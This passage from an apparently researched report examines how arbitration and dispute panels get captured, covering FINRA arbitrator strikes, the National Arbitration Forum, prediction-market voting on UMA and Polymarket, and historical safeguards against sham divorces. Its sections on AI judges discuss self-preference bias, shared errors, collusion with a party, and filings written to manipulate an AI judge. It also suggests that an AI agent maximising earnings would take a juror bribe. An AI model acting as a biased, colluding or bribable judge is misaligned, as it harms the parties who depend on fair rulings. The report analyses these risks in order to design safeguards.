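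The researchers estimate that if neither side had a say in choosing arbitrators, the average award would rise from 53% to 61% of the claim. That increase would be worth about $60,000 to the customer on the average claim, which is pulled up by a few very large claims, and about $19,000 on the median claim. About 60% of the difference comes from firms striking the most generous arbitrators, and the other 40% comes from the roster as a whole favouring firms.

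That tilt would affect even a customer who knew every arbitrator's record. She could use her strikes as well as the firm does, but the arbitrators on her list would already have adjusted to most customers knowing nothing. If all customers were well informed, the tilt would disappear. Each informed customer therefore helps the others slightly, but has no reason to consider that benefit to others when deciding whether to pay for a specialist lawyer.

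### When more choice hurts

Giving both parties more say in who judges them seems fair, and it would help customers who could use it. Egan and colleagues used their model to estimate what several changes would do when only firms are informed:

| Change | Effect on the average award, in percentage points of the claim |
|---|---|
| Six strikes each instead of four, from a list of ten | −6 |
| A list of 15 names instead of ten, with four strikes each | +3.7 |
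| A list of 15 names with six strikes each | −0.7 |
| Double the arbitrators' fee | −6 |
| Cut the fee by a quarter | about +1 |
| Keep the strikes, but with arbitrators who don't care about future work | about +1 |
| Random appointment with no strikes | +8 |

Extra strikes hurt customers because firms can remove more of the generous arbitrators and because the others have more reason to avoid looking generous. With a longer list, a firm's strikes remove a smaller share of the arbitrators. In 2017 FINRA increased both the number of strikes and the length of the list for public arbitrators (those without ties to the industry), and the model suggests that the effects roughly cancelled out.

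In the model, higher fees make arbitrators try harder to please the side that knows their records, because they lose more income when they aren't chosen for a case. Some reformers have proposed higher fees on the opposite theory, that well-paid arbitrators would set aside their biases.

Removing arbitrators' concern about future work has a surprisingly small effect. This is probably because arbitrators who ruled exactly as they believed would differ more from one another, which would make the firm's ability to strike candidates more valuable.

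### The National Arbitration Forum

At FINRA, a computer draws the list of arbitrators, so firms can only influence who is left on it. The National Arbitration Forum gave companies more influence. Credit-card companies named the Forum in their contracts, and its staff then assigned the arbitrators. The Forum became the largest American provider of arbitration for consumer debts.

In July 2009, the Minnesota Attorney General alleged that the same investors had stakes in both the Forum and a major debt collector. According to the complaint, a group of New York funds called Accretive had paid $42 million in 2007 for 40% of Forthright, the company that ran the Forum's cases and received most of its revenue. The group also owned 68.7% of Axiant, a collection agency that had taken over the law firm Mann Bracken's collections operations. In 2006, firms that later merged into Mann Bracken filed 125,000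 (58%) of the 214,000 debt claims the Forum processed.

The complaint also quotes a November 2006 e-mail in which a Forum executive suggested buying the stake through a new fund, with "no public information connecting Accretive" to it. The Forum told consumers on its website that it had no relationship with any party that used its services.

The state sued on 14 July, and within days the Forum agreed to leave the consumer arbitration business. The settlement took effect on 24 July, according to Ballard Spahr's *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009). The Forum could still handle other work, such as disputes over internet domain names.

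MPR News' *'Neutral' credit dispute arbitrator to cease operations* reports that the Forum denied the accusations and attributed its exit to mounting legal costs. The Forum also pointed out that the complaint did not accuse its arbitrators of holding unfair hearings, according to the Federalist Society's *National Arbitration Forum Settlement with Minnesota Attorney General* (2009). The state had sued for consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and false advertising, but the case settled before any court tested the evidence.

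*Arbitration Abuse* (2009), a report by the Democratic majority's staff on the House Oversight Committee, compared 230 claims that one debt buyer had filed with the Forum. The claims were identical except for the debtor, the amount and the date of default. Two arbitrators dismissed all 58 claims they handled, while three others granted the other 172 in full.

The Forum's rules allowed an arbitrator to dismiss a claim if the debtor received notice of it more than 120 days after filing. The rule applied to 160 of the claims. The two arbitrators who dismissed everything used it 48 times, and the other three never used it in the 112 cases where they could have.

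The Forum's dependence on creditors for business is a better explanation for those rulings than common ownership, because the arbitrators made them before Accretive bought its stake. One arbitrator in Maine received no more cases there after he dismissed defective claims. The Forum had adopted a new written rule that excluded him, apparently because he wasn't a Maine lawyer.

Paul Bland, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Justice, gave Congress a similar example in *'Arbitration' or 'Arbitrary'* (Bland, 2009). The Harvard law professor Elizabeth Bartholet awarded a consumer $48,000 in a case against a credit-card company. The company then objected to her, and the Forum removed her from 11 other cases involving the company. In letters to the parties, the Forum attributed her removal to a "scheduling conflict". Another former arbitrator said he would give the card companies "everything they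 wanted and more just to keep the business coming".

These are individual accounts, and Bland's organisation had often challenged arbitration clauses in court. But the Forum's caseload shows how much an arbitrator could lose by displeasing creditors. Public Citizen found that 28 arbitrators handled 90% of about 19,000 Forum cases in California, or roughly 600 each. The American Arbitration Association spread its work much more widely. In 2006, it appointed 535 arbitrators to 930 consumer cases, and most of them heard only one, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Justice or Avarice* (2009). An arbitrator who expects only one case has less reason to please parties who might bring others.

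### Do repeat players just have better cases?

*Justice or Avarice*, written by the committee's Republican minority staff, argued that critics were blaming arbitration for a problem with debt collection. Creditors won about 94% of the Forum's California cases, but they also won 96–99% of debt cases in major-city courts. Most debtors never respond to a claim, whether in arbitration or in court, and many owe the money. On this view, repeat players win often because they bring stronger cases.

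Win rates vary with who files the claim. In the American Arbitration Association's consumer cases from early 2007, businesses won 74% of the claims they filed and consumers won 48% of theirs. A high win rate for creditors is therefore weak evidence of bias.

A similar win rate in court is also weak evidence that the arbitration was fair. The minority's own report describes New York courts in which 80% of debt cases ended by default and judges routinely accepted inadequate proof. Bland adds that defenders of the Forum often relied on a 1990 article about court outcomes. The article predates the rapid growth of companies that buy old debts, often without the documents to prove them.

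The comparison of 230 claims is more informative, because the creditor's case was about equally strong whoever heard it. It shows that the choice of arbitrator could decide the result, but not how often the Forum chose arbitrators to influence it.

Employment cases are harder to interpret. In *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011), Colvin examined 3,945 cases that the American Arbitration Association handled between 2003 and 2007 under procedures written by employers. Employees won 21.4% of the 1,213 cases that ended in an award. They won less often against employers that had been in several cases, and received less when they did win. They also did worse on average when the same arbitrator had heard more than one case involving that employer.

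Colvin notes that large employers' resources and expertise could explain their general advantage. A large employer may have a better personnel department and so dismiss fewer people unlawfully. An experienced employer may know which claims to settle. About 59% of the cases settled, and if employers settled the strongest claims, the arbitrators would mostly have heard weak ones.

These explanations fit less well with the finding that employees do worse before an arbitrator who has already heard the same employer's cases. Arbitrators might be favouring the employer in the hope of more work. But the employer might also keep choosing an arbitrator who has always been sceptical of employees' claims and isn't trying to please anyone. Employees would do worse in both cases, but only in the first would arbitrators be changing their rulings to get work.

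Experience with arbitration can also help consumers and employees. In *Arbitration Nation*, Chandrasekher and Horton (2019) studied 40,775 cases filed with four providers between 2010 and 2016. Businesses that appeared repeatedly did better, but so did law firms that repeatedly represented consumers and employees. In several settings, having a lawyer with arbitration experience affected a plaintiff's chance of winning more than any other factor. That advantage could come from choosing arbitrators well, arguing well or accepting only good cases, and win rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

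The FINRA data come closest to separating arbitrators' leanings from the strength of the cases they hear. Egan and colleagues compared arbitrators on the same list for the same case, so differences in case strength could not explain why firm-friendly arbitrators were selected more often. Those arbitrators might still seem firm-friendly only because they usually hear weak claims. Egan and colleagues tested this using the distance between an arbitrator's home and the hearing, which affects who takes a case but should have little to do with its merits. Their estimates barely changed.

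There is therefore good evidence that striking arbitrators favours the informed side in securities disputes. How biased the roster is remains less certain, because nobody can observe what arbitrators privately consider fair and the estimate depends on the model.

### Arbitrators who are also lawyers

An arbitrator may have a stake in a case even if they don't hope to be appointed again. Arbitrators who hear foreign investors' claims against governments under investment treaties often also work as lawyers in other cases of the same kind. Lawyers call this double-hatting.

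*The Ethics and Empirics of Double Hatting*, published by the European Society of International Law, reports research by Malcolm Langford, Daniel Behn and Runar Hilleren Lie on people who work as both arbitrators and lawyers. In 47% of the investment cases they studied (509 cases), at least one arbitrator was working as a lawyer in another case at the same time. In 190 of these, a lawyer arguing the case was also sitting as an arbitrator elsewhere.

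The main worry, according to the University of Oslo, is that arbitrators might rule in ways that help them as lawyers. Suppose a treaty promises investors "fair treatment". An arbitrator who represents an investor in another case could interpret the phrase broadly and then cite the ruling for her client. The bakers used their ruling against the mill in much the same way, but here the arbitrator herself would want the precedent. The figures show how often this opportunity arises, but not that any arbitrator took it.

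Some tribunals have removed an arbitrator without proof of actual bias. CTIL's *Between Roles* gives the example of *ICS v. Argentina* (2009), in which an arbitrator was also working as a lawyer in a separate case against Argentina. He had disclosed this and said that the two cases were factually unrelated. The challenge to him succeeded on the ground that his work as a lawyer could still compromise his judgment.

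The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has since adopted a code of conduct for arbitrators in investment disputes. It requires independence and impartiality and regulates double-hatting. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2023) welcomed the code but warned that if lawyers had to give up their other work when first appointed as arbitrators, many could not afford to accept, and the pool of arbitrators would shrink.

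That is a real drawback, but newcomers are not mainly responsible for double hatting. *A Possible Approach to Transitional Double Hatting in Investor-State Arbitration* (2017) notes that many of the most powerful arbitrators dominate the practice. *Dual Hats and Arbitrator Diversity* quotes the finding that these arbitrators have many appointments and comparatively little work as lawyers. They could give up that work more easily than newcomers could, so a limit that began only after several appointments would address much of the problem while burdening newcomers less. It is still unclear whether UNCITRAL's code has changed how arbitrators rule.

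### Disclosure and random appointment

California requires arbitration providers to publish the arbitrator's name, the company's name and the result of each consumer case. Colvin and Public Citizen both used these records in their research, but the law has been less dependable as a check on providers. The House Oversight Committee's majority staff found that the Forum had left out thousands of cases, including all those filed by one debt collector. The Forum also left out the arbitrators' names in its filings for late 2008.

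Complete records might not help consumers much either. FINRA sends each customer a report on every arbitrator on the list, including past case numbers. A customer could look up those cases and work out which arbitrators were generous, but Egan and colleagues think customers are unlikely to do this, because having to do even a little searching keeps people from making good choices in much simpler situations.

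A customer's AI agent could do this work cheaply. If nearly every customer had such an agent, the model predicts that the average award would rise to about 60% of the claim, close to the result of random appointment. Awards would also become more consistent, because both sides would strike the most extreme arbitrators. If only a few customers had an agent, arbitrators would have little reason to change. No experiment has tested this prediction, which assumes that the agent would be on its customer's side.

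The best evidence is for limiting the parties' influence. Before 2007, each side in a securities case could strike as many names as it liked. When a limit of four took effect, firms' advantage from knowing more fell by more than half, and average awards rose by about five percentage points. This change was measured, but the researchers also used it to set *θ*, so it isn't an independent check on the model's prediction for random appointment.

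Random appointment has a drawback for customers who dislike risk. The present system removes some of the most unusual arbitrators, which makes the spread of awards 24% narrower than under a random draw. A customer who has lost her savings might reasonably prefer a smaller but more predictable award. A random draw is also only as fair as the pool it draws from, and in Stone's draft protocol that pool belongs to SwarmSync.

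## Can panels of AI judges or token-holding jurors be captured?

How well a random draw protects the parties depends on how much of the pool one interest controls and how many votes it needs. In Stone's draft protocol, a panel of five decides a small claim by three votes, and an appeal takes four. If the pool is large, one interest's chances of filling the seats are:

| Share of the pool it controls | At least two seats | At least three seats | At least four seats |
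|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 47% | 16% | 3% |
| 50% | 81% | 50% | 19% |
| 70% | 97% | 84% | 53% |

The four-vote rule makes an appeal harder to win but easier to block, because two panelists are enough to keep the other side from reaching four votes. The draft doesn't specify what happens if neither side gets four. If the first ruling stands in that case, colluders who won it would need only two seats on the appeal panel to keep it.

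Filing repeatedly also raises the chance of capturing a panel. The bakers needed only one ruling to cite against the mill, and a group that controls 30% of the pool has an 83% chance of holding a majority on the panel in at least one of ten cases.

These figures assume that the other judges make up their minds separately, which AI judges running on the same model may not do. Suppose nobody controls any of the pool, but 60% of the arbitrators run on one model, and that model misreads "morning delivery" in the mill's contract. It would have a majority on 68% of panels, and the mill would lose all those cases. To the mill, this would look much like a captured pool. Four different problems can produce similar rulings:

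| Problem | What happens | How it could hurt the mill |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A judge leans towards some parties or texts for reasons unrelated to the merits. | The judge prefers filings written by its own model. |
| Common error | Several judges make the same mistake. | All five misread "morning". |
| Capture | The judges come to serve one group of users or owners. | A company that sells agents to bakeries also runs most of the pool. |
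| Collusion | Judges cooperate with one another or with a party at someone else's expense. | Four arbitrators agree to rule for the bakers in return for a payment. |

Removing a corrupt arbitrator ends the collusion, but replacing a mistaken one does not correct the error if the new arbitrator runs on the same model.

### Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave AI judges pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

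A standard formula converts this correlation, *ρ*, into the number of independent judges that would supply as much information as a panel of *n*:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

For these three judges the answer is 1.4. Adding more judges like them could not raise it above 1/*ρ*, or about 1.8. The figure measures how much information the panel loses and doesn't predict how often its majority will be right.

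Stone recommends varying the model providers in the pool, but that may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open models was much lower, at 0.07. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading models raised the panel's value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8.

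The small models were also much less accurate. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second set of 300 pairs, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best. A dispute service would therefore have to test its panel on the kind of case it hears.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result with nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges, compared with 5.8 for people. The panel was right 72% of the time, barely more often than its best member. Independent judges of the same quality should have been right about 94% of the time.

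When Kohli's nine AI judges all agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 sentence pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But a party that lost unanimously before such a panel would have less reason to trust the result than the vote suggests.

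Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

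The judges in these experiments made shared errors even though they had nothing to gain from a particular answer and no way to coordinate. This complicates Stone's proposal to watch for arbitrators whose rulings correlate, because it could flag two honest arbitrators built on leading models.

### Whose filing does an AI judge prefer?

If AI agents write the filings, an AI judge may run on the same model as one side's agent. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested AI judges on medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments.

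Hiding the names of the models removed only about 8% of this bias, so taking the agents' names off their filings would probably do little. The judges seem to prefer answers like those they would write themselves. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that labels stating who wrote a text do bias judges, in both directions.

An AI judge's preference for its own output can extend to related models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges of images and text, the judge favoured the other model in nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen models. The size of a judge's preference for its own output varies widely, and some models underrate themselves. *UDA* (2025) reports figures from −38% to +90% on a single set of questions. A dispute-resolution service would therefore have to measure the bias of each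 model it used.

Some of this apparent loyalty may come from shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges gave too much credit to weaker models, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. If a bakery's agent misread the mill's contract, a judge running on the same model might misread it the same way and accept the agent's interpretation.

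How a party presents its case can also affect the result. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that judge speech. The models consistently rewarded louder audio and preferred content-rich speech more strongly than human listeners did. This would matter in a spoken hearing, though the draft protocols rely on written evidence. In written comparisons, some AI judges prefer whichever answer comes first.

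All these biases can arise without anyone arranging them. They could lead to capture if one company supplied both the judges and many of the parties' agents, because its customers would keep winning and it would have little reason to correct the bias. People can also write filings to manipulate an AI judge.

### How AI judges compare with human ones

On clear legal questions, recent models have followed the law more consistently than human judges. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated with AI models an experiment in which 61 US federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. One state capped the injured woman's damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while the other allowed the full $750,000. The researchers varied where the accident happened, which court heard the case and which party seemed more sympathetic.

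GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the human judges did so 52% of the time. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%, so some of them may have been trying to avoid an unfair result. One of the two legal tests also left room for discretion, so not every departure was clearly a mistake.

Posner and Saran (2026) found a similar difference in an earlier experiment, reported in *Judge AI*. They gave GPT-4o an appeal by a man convicted of aiding war crimes. When precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of federal judges did. Sympathy seems to have influenced the judges but not the model, though the study had only 31 judges, spread over four versions of the case.

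Despite these results, AI judges don't always give the same answer. *Silicon Formalism* cites a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) in which older models decided invented legal disputes, and some gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), an AI judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time. Agreeing with oneself should be easier than agreeing with someone else, so this figure is hard to compare with the 81% agreement among people in an earlier study, though the comparison is sometimes made.

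Consistency has a drawback where the law is unclear. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues had three Thai bar examiners and 26 AI models grade the same 15 exam answers. The grading rules didn't specify how to score an answer that reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2.

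Twenty-two of the 26 models graded in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the third examiner's view. This is a small test, because the contested answers all came from one question. But if models generally miss the minority reading, a party relying on it could lose before every panel, including on appeal. The models may not be wrong in such a case, but their agreement would hide the disagreement among qualified people.

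Posner and Saran also gave the models a written argument from each side. The bakers' arbitrator would have heard only one side, so GPT-5's perfect record doesn't show that it would notice a sham dispute. An AI judge has no fee to lose if a party dislikes its rulings, unlike the arbitrators whom brokerage firms strike from lists. But the company that sells the judge's services has fees to lose, and it can change every copy of the judge at once.

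### Jurors who stake tokens

Some online systems avoid a central list of judges by letting anyone who buys a digital token become a juror. Kleros, an arbitration service built on the Ethereum blockchain, draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token, and a larger stake improves the chance of being chosen. Jurors who vote with the majority are paid, and the others lose part of their stake. A losing party can appeal to a larger jury.

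Paying jurors for agreeing with one another is meant to produce honest rulings, because jurors who can't confer should expect each other to choose the obvious true answer. This works less well when no answer is obvious. Stone's draft cites data from Kleros suggesting that about 40% of its cases depend on ambiguous instructions. In those cases, jurors are paid for guessing which reading the others will prefer.

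UMA, the system that settles bets on the prediction market Polymarket, uses jurors only for disputed questions. Someone proposes a result and posts a bond. The result stands if nobody challenges it within a set period, usually between two hours and two days. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a disputed question goes to UMA's token holders, who vote over two to four days. Their votes stay sealed until voting ends, and those who vote incorrectly lose tokens.

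As in Stone's draft, most cases are settled because nobody objects. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Even fewer questions reach a vote, because a first challenge can restart the process.

UMA lets all token holders vote, rather than a randomly drawn panel, and weights their votes by the number of tokens they hold. Someone with 30% of the tokens can't win through a lucky draw, but a group with enough tokens to pass the voting threshold can win every time. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, found that the top five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and that the top 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide a vote. The true concentration could be higher, because one person can own several wallets, or lower, because one wallet can hold tokens for many people.

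UMA is designed so that buying enough tokens to corrupt a vote should cost more than anyone could gain from it. But this doesn't deter people who already own enough tokens. *SoK* adds that a successful attack could lower the token's price and make the next attack cheaper. An outsider might also influence the vote without buying any tokens.

### A bribe that might never be paid

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) explains how a briber could, at no cost, control a jury whose members are paid for voting with the majority. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, credited the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. Suppose each juror earns $10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises $11 to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins.

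| | You vote for the true answer | You vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the true answer | $10 | $11, from the briber |
| Most others vote for the false answer | $0 | $10 |

A juror earns more by voting for the false answer, whatever the others do. If all jurors reason this way, the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing. The jurors only have to believe that the briber would pay, which an automated escrow could guarantee. They don't have to trust one another or expect the bribe to work. The briber would capture the panel without any collusion among the jurors, because each juror responds only to the offer.

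Buterin considers several defenses against bribery. One is to let each round of jurors decide who voted correctly in the previous round, so that a briber would have to corrupt every later round too. However, a briber who actually paid for one much later round could give jurors in all the earlier rounds a reason to vote the briber's way.

Large deposits work better. If jurors can lose $1,000 for voting with the minority, a briber has to promise each of them more than $1,010 instead of $10. The briber owes money only if the false answer loses, so on a jury of 1,000 it would have to pay at most 499 people. It would need to show that it could pay about $504,000, up from about $5,000. It would still pay nothing if the false answer won, so deposits only exclude bribers who can't raise the money.

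Jurors could also try to exploit the briber by having 51% vote for the truth and 49% take the bribe. The true answer would win and the briber would have to pay. But each juror would rather be among the 49%, so the arrangement would tend to collapse.

A commenter in a discussion started by DanielVarga (2015), in *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* questioned whether voting for the false answer is always better. The doubt is reasonable for small juries, where one vote can decide the result. If five jurors split three to two for the truth, a truthful juror who switched would make the false answer win and earn the same $10. None of the three has a reason to switch, so the true answer can win, and the briber then has to pay the two who voted for the false one. But the split is fragile, because voting for the false answer never pays less than voting for the truth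 and sometimes pays more.

The argument also assumes that jurors care only about money. Buterin notes that Bitcoin's system for confirming payments has a similar weakness and has survived, possibly because enough participants are altruistic. AI agents might offer less of this protection, because an agent that stakes tokens for its principal, with instructions only to maximise earnings, would have no reason to refuse the bribe. No experiment appears to have tested this.

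### Polymarket's disputed rulings

Two Polymarket bets in 2025 led to accusations that large token holders had taken control of UMA's votes. The first was on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April, with about $7 million at stake. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* reports that the market's odds of a "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although there was no official agreement. Anyone could propose a result by posting a $750 bond.

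Polymarket's Ukraine market paid out on "yes" after a large UMA holder cast a large number of votes for that result, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling went against users' expectations but refused to refund them.

This is the stronger case for capture because the ruling conflicted with a fairly clear fact, but the votes alone don't prove it. Holders who had bet on "yes" would have been judging their own case, but those without a bet might have misread the rules or followed what they expected others to do. *SoK* says that a large holder who visibly backs a wrong answer early can make others afraid to vote for the truth. Sealed votes reduce this pressure, but a holder can still announce its position.

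The second bet was on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and people disagreed about whether it was a suit. According to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, the market drew more than $200 million in trading. Users proposed and challenged both answers before the token holders decided on "no".

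Traders complained that a few token holders had too much control. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* quotes UMA co-founder Hart Lambur's reply that there was "no evidence of manipulation". An unclear question could have produced the same ruling without any misconduct. Votes were concentrated enough for a few holders to capture UMA, but that doesn't show they did so in this case.

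### What changed afterwards

UMA later introduced a version of its system that can restrict who proposes a result. Nechepurenko warns that the current documentation doesn't show which past markets enforced this restriction. An approved proposer might have been less likely to report a mineral deal that hadn't happened. But the change doesn't affect who votes, so a few large token holders could still decide a disputed question.

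Polymarket's market creators can also clarify the rules while a bet is open. Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications, most issued before anyone had proposed a result. Clarifications can prevent arguments over words like "suit", but they give the creator some power over who wins.

Large disputes have continued. In June 2026, traders were arguing over whether an interim agreement with Iran met a contract's requirement for a "permanent" peace, with $345 million at stake (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of deciding results can be manipulated. In October, Polymarket was testing a rebuilt system with interchangeable ways of deciding results (Smith, 2026, *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction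 Markets*).

AI judges could replace the token holders. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, the best model matched UMA's final ruling in 232 of 259 disputes. But the study counted those rulings as the correct answers, so disagreeing with a captured vote would have lowered a model's score.

Stone's draft takes the opposite route and would eventually move from SwarmSync's pool to token-staked arbitrators, if legal review allows, to keep one operator from dominating. UMA's experience suggests that this could replace one dominant operator with a few dominant token holders, whom the parties might not be able to identify.

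## Which safeguards do these literatures recommend, and would they work among AI agents?

Courts have often discovered sham disputes because an outsider happened to appear. Wyman Moor heard about *Lord v. Veazie* because he was already in a dispute over the same river, and another creditor objected to the invented loan in Liaoning. To rely less on chance, some legal systems appoint officials to object or let outsiders reopen cases decided without them. Competition authorities try to get colluders to report one another.

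| Safeguard | Route it blocks | Where it has been used | Record | What an automated system would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official opponent | Sham disputes | Catholic annulments, English divorces | Courts cancelled many divorces, but nobody knows how many shams got through. | An independent agent that can gather evidence and appeal |
| An outsider's suit to undo a ruling | Sham disputes, some settlements | France, China | Established in law, with little data on results | Notice to outsiders and a way to reopen cases |
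| A search for links between cases | Sham disputes | English divorce courts, Chinese prosecutors | Good against crude schemes | Verified owners and a searchable list of parties |
| Leniency for the first to report | Cartels' tribunals, sham disputes | American and European cartel law | A core tool against human cartels | Identities that agents can't discard |
| Audits, partly at random | All four, if auditors look beyond the file | Public procurement, electricity markets | Useful for finding rigged bids, untested on disputes | An outside auditor and a real penalty |
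| A judge's approval of settlements | Settlements at others' expense | US class actions | Mixed | Review of small settlements in batches |
| A duty to file settlements | Settlements at others' expense | US drug patents | Fairly good, though a court ruling also helped | A record of side deals |
| Limits on choosing the judge | Capture | US securities arbitration | Fairly good | A random draw from a pool that no party controls |
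| Varied AI judges | Capture | Experiments | Weak, because different models share errors | Tests on the kind of case the panel hears |
| Published rulings | Sham disputes, capture | Courts, California consumer arbitration | Mixed, and can help cartels | A way to publish reasoning without prices |

Except for the experiments on AI judges, these records come from people, so most of the last column is inference.

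### A lawyer for the marriage

In the 18th century, a Catholic couple who both wanted to separate could seek an annulment, a ruling that their marriage had never been valid. One spouse asked for it and the other stayed away, so the judge heard only one side. On 3 November 1741, Pope Benedict XIV created the defender of the bond, a lawyer who would argue that the marriage was valid.

Catholic Answers' *Defender of the Matrimonial Tie* describes a defender, appointed by each bishop, who must argue that a marriage is valid even if one of the spouses is already doing so. If the court doesn't summon the defender, the case is void. The defender can see every document, question witnesses and bring new evidence at any time. If the first court annuls the marriage and nobody else appeals, the defender must appeal. Once two courts have agreed to annul it, the defender can stop unless he or she feels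 bound in conscience to appeal again.

Some couples soon resisted by signing agreements that whoever appealed against an annulment would pay the other. In May 1743, Benedict XIV wrote to the Polish bishops in *Validity of Marriages* about litigants' "new deceptions and subterfuges". He declared these agreements void and threatened the spouses, and any judge who helped them, with excommunication. He also barred Polish courts from carrying out an annulment until cardinals in Rome had reviewed both judgments.

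The letter shows that collusion continued in Poland, but it gives no figures, so annulments may still have become rarer. It doesn't explain why the agreements mattered when the defender had to appeal anyway. Perhaps some courts were ignoring the new rule.

Benedict XIV blamed much of the trouble on careless weddings. Priests who didn't know the couple skipped the usual checks, which left defects that a spouse could use years later to end the marriage. He told pastors to question the bride and groom separately before the wedding. AI agents could also settle what a contract means before they sign it. Stone's draft protocol requires a tool that turns plain English into tests that software can run. If the mill's contract had defined "morning" as before nine, the bakers would have had no ambiguity to exploit.

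Requiring an opponent also delays honest people. The Church later relaxed the duty to appeal, which from 1889 no longer applied to certain marriages that indisputable facts showed to be invalid.

### The Queen's Proctor

Under English law, a government lawyer called the Queen's Proctor (or King's Proctor) could choose which divorces to oppose. Courts granted a divorce in two stages, and the couple normally had to wait six weeks between them. The National Archives' *HM Procurator General* notes that this gap gave the Proctor time to investigate. Savage (1989), in *The Divorce Court and the Queen's/King's Proctor*, explains that the Proctor looked for couples who had colluded and for petitioners whose own misconduct disqualified them from divorce.

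Official figures in Hansard (1905) show that courts granted 636 provisional divorces in 1904. In the year to March 1905, the Proctor intervened in 23 cases. Courts cancelled the divorce in 18, the Proctor dropped one because the petitioner had made an honest mistake about the law, and four were undecided. Winning 18 of 19 finished cases suggests that the Proctor chose strong ones, but the figures don't show how many collusive couples escaped, or separate collusion from misconduct.

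The office stayed small. Hansard (1946) records 161 interventions in just over eight years, or about 20 a year. The New Law Journal reports that around 1984 two lawyers were investigating about 100 cases a year.

Mistaken interventions by the Proctor could hurt the people involved. A 1925 newspaper report in Papers Past describes a man who had already remarried when the Proctor intervened, which made him and his new wife bigamists. The accusation turned out to be baseless, and the Proctor withdrew. The same report describes a couple who signed an agreement that the husband would hit his wife to help her get a divorce. An Australian law quoted by the High Court of Australia let courts make the parties pay the cost of an intervention.

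A dispute service could borrow from both offices. Appointing an official opponent in every $40 case would be wasteful, but the service could require one when nobody contested a claim and the ruling would influence other people's contracts. The escrow could pay out immediately while the opponent took a few weeks to decide whether to challenge the ruling's use in later cases.

An AI agent could do this job cheaply, though no experiment has tested one. It would have to look outside the case file, as the defender and the Proctor could. In the bakers' case, it would have to ask the mill when deliveries had always been made. It should also run on a different model from the judges, and the company that runs the service should not be able to dismiss it for objecting too often.

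### One mailbox in Maidenhead

Court staff, not the Proctor's office, discovered the largest recent English divorce fraud. Herring's *The divorce debacle* reports that 180 suspicious petitions reached 137 different county courts between August 2010 and February 2012. Most courts therefore saw only one or two. LCCSA's *Judge dismisses 180 divorces over 'industrial-scale fraud'* (2014) reports that a member of staff at Burnley noticed the same Maidenhead address in two files, both involving Italians. The address was a mailbox, and 179 of the petitions had used it as proof that someone lived in England or Wales. The judge set aside all 180 petitions.

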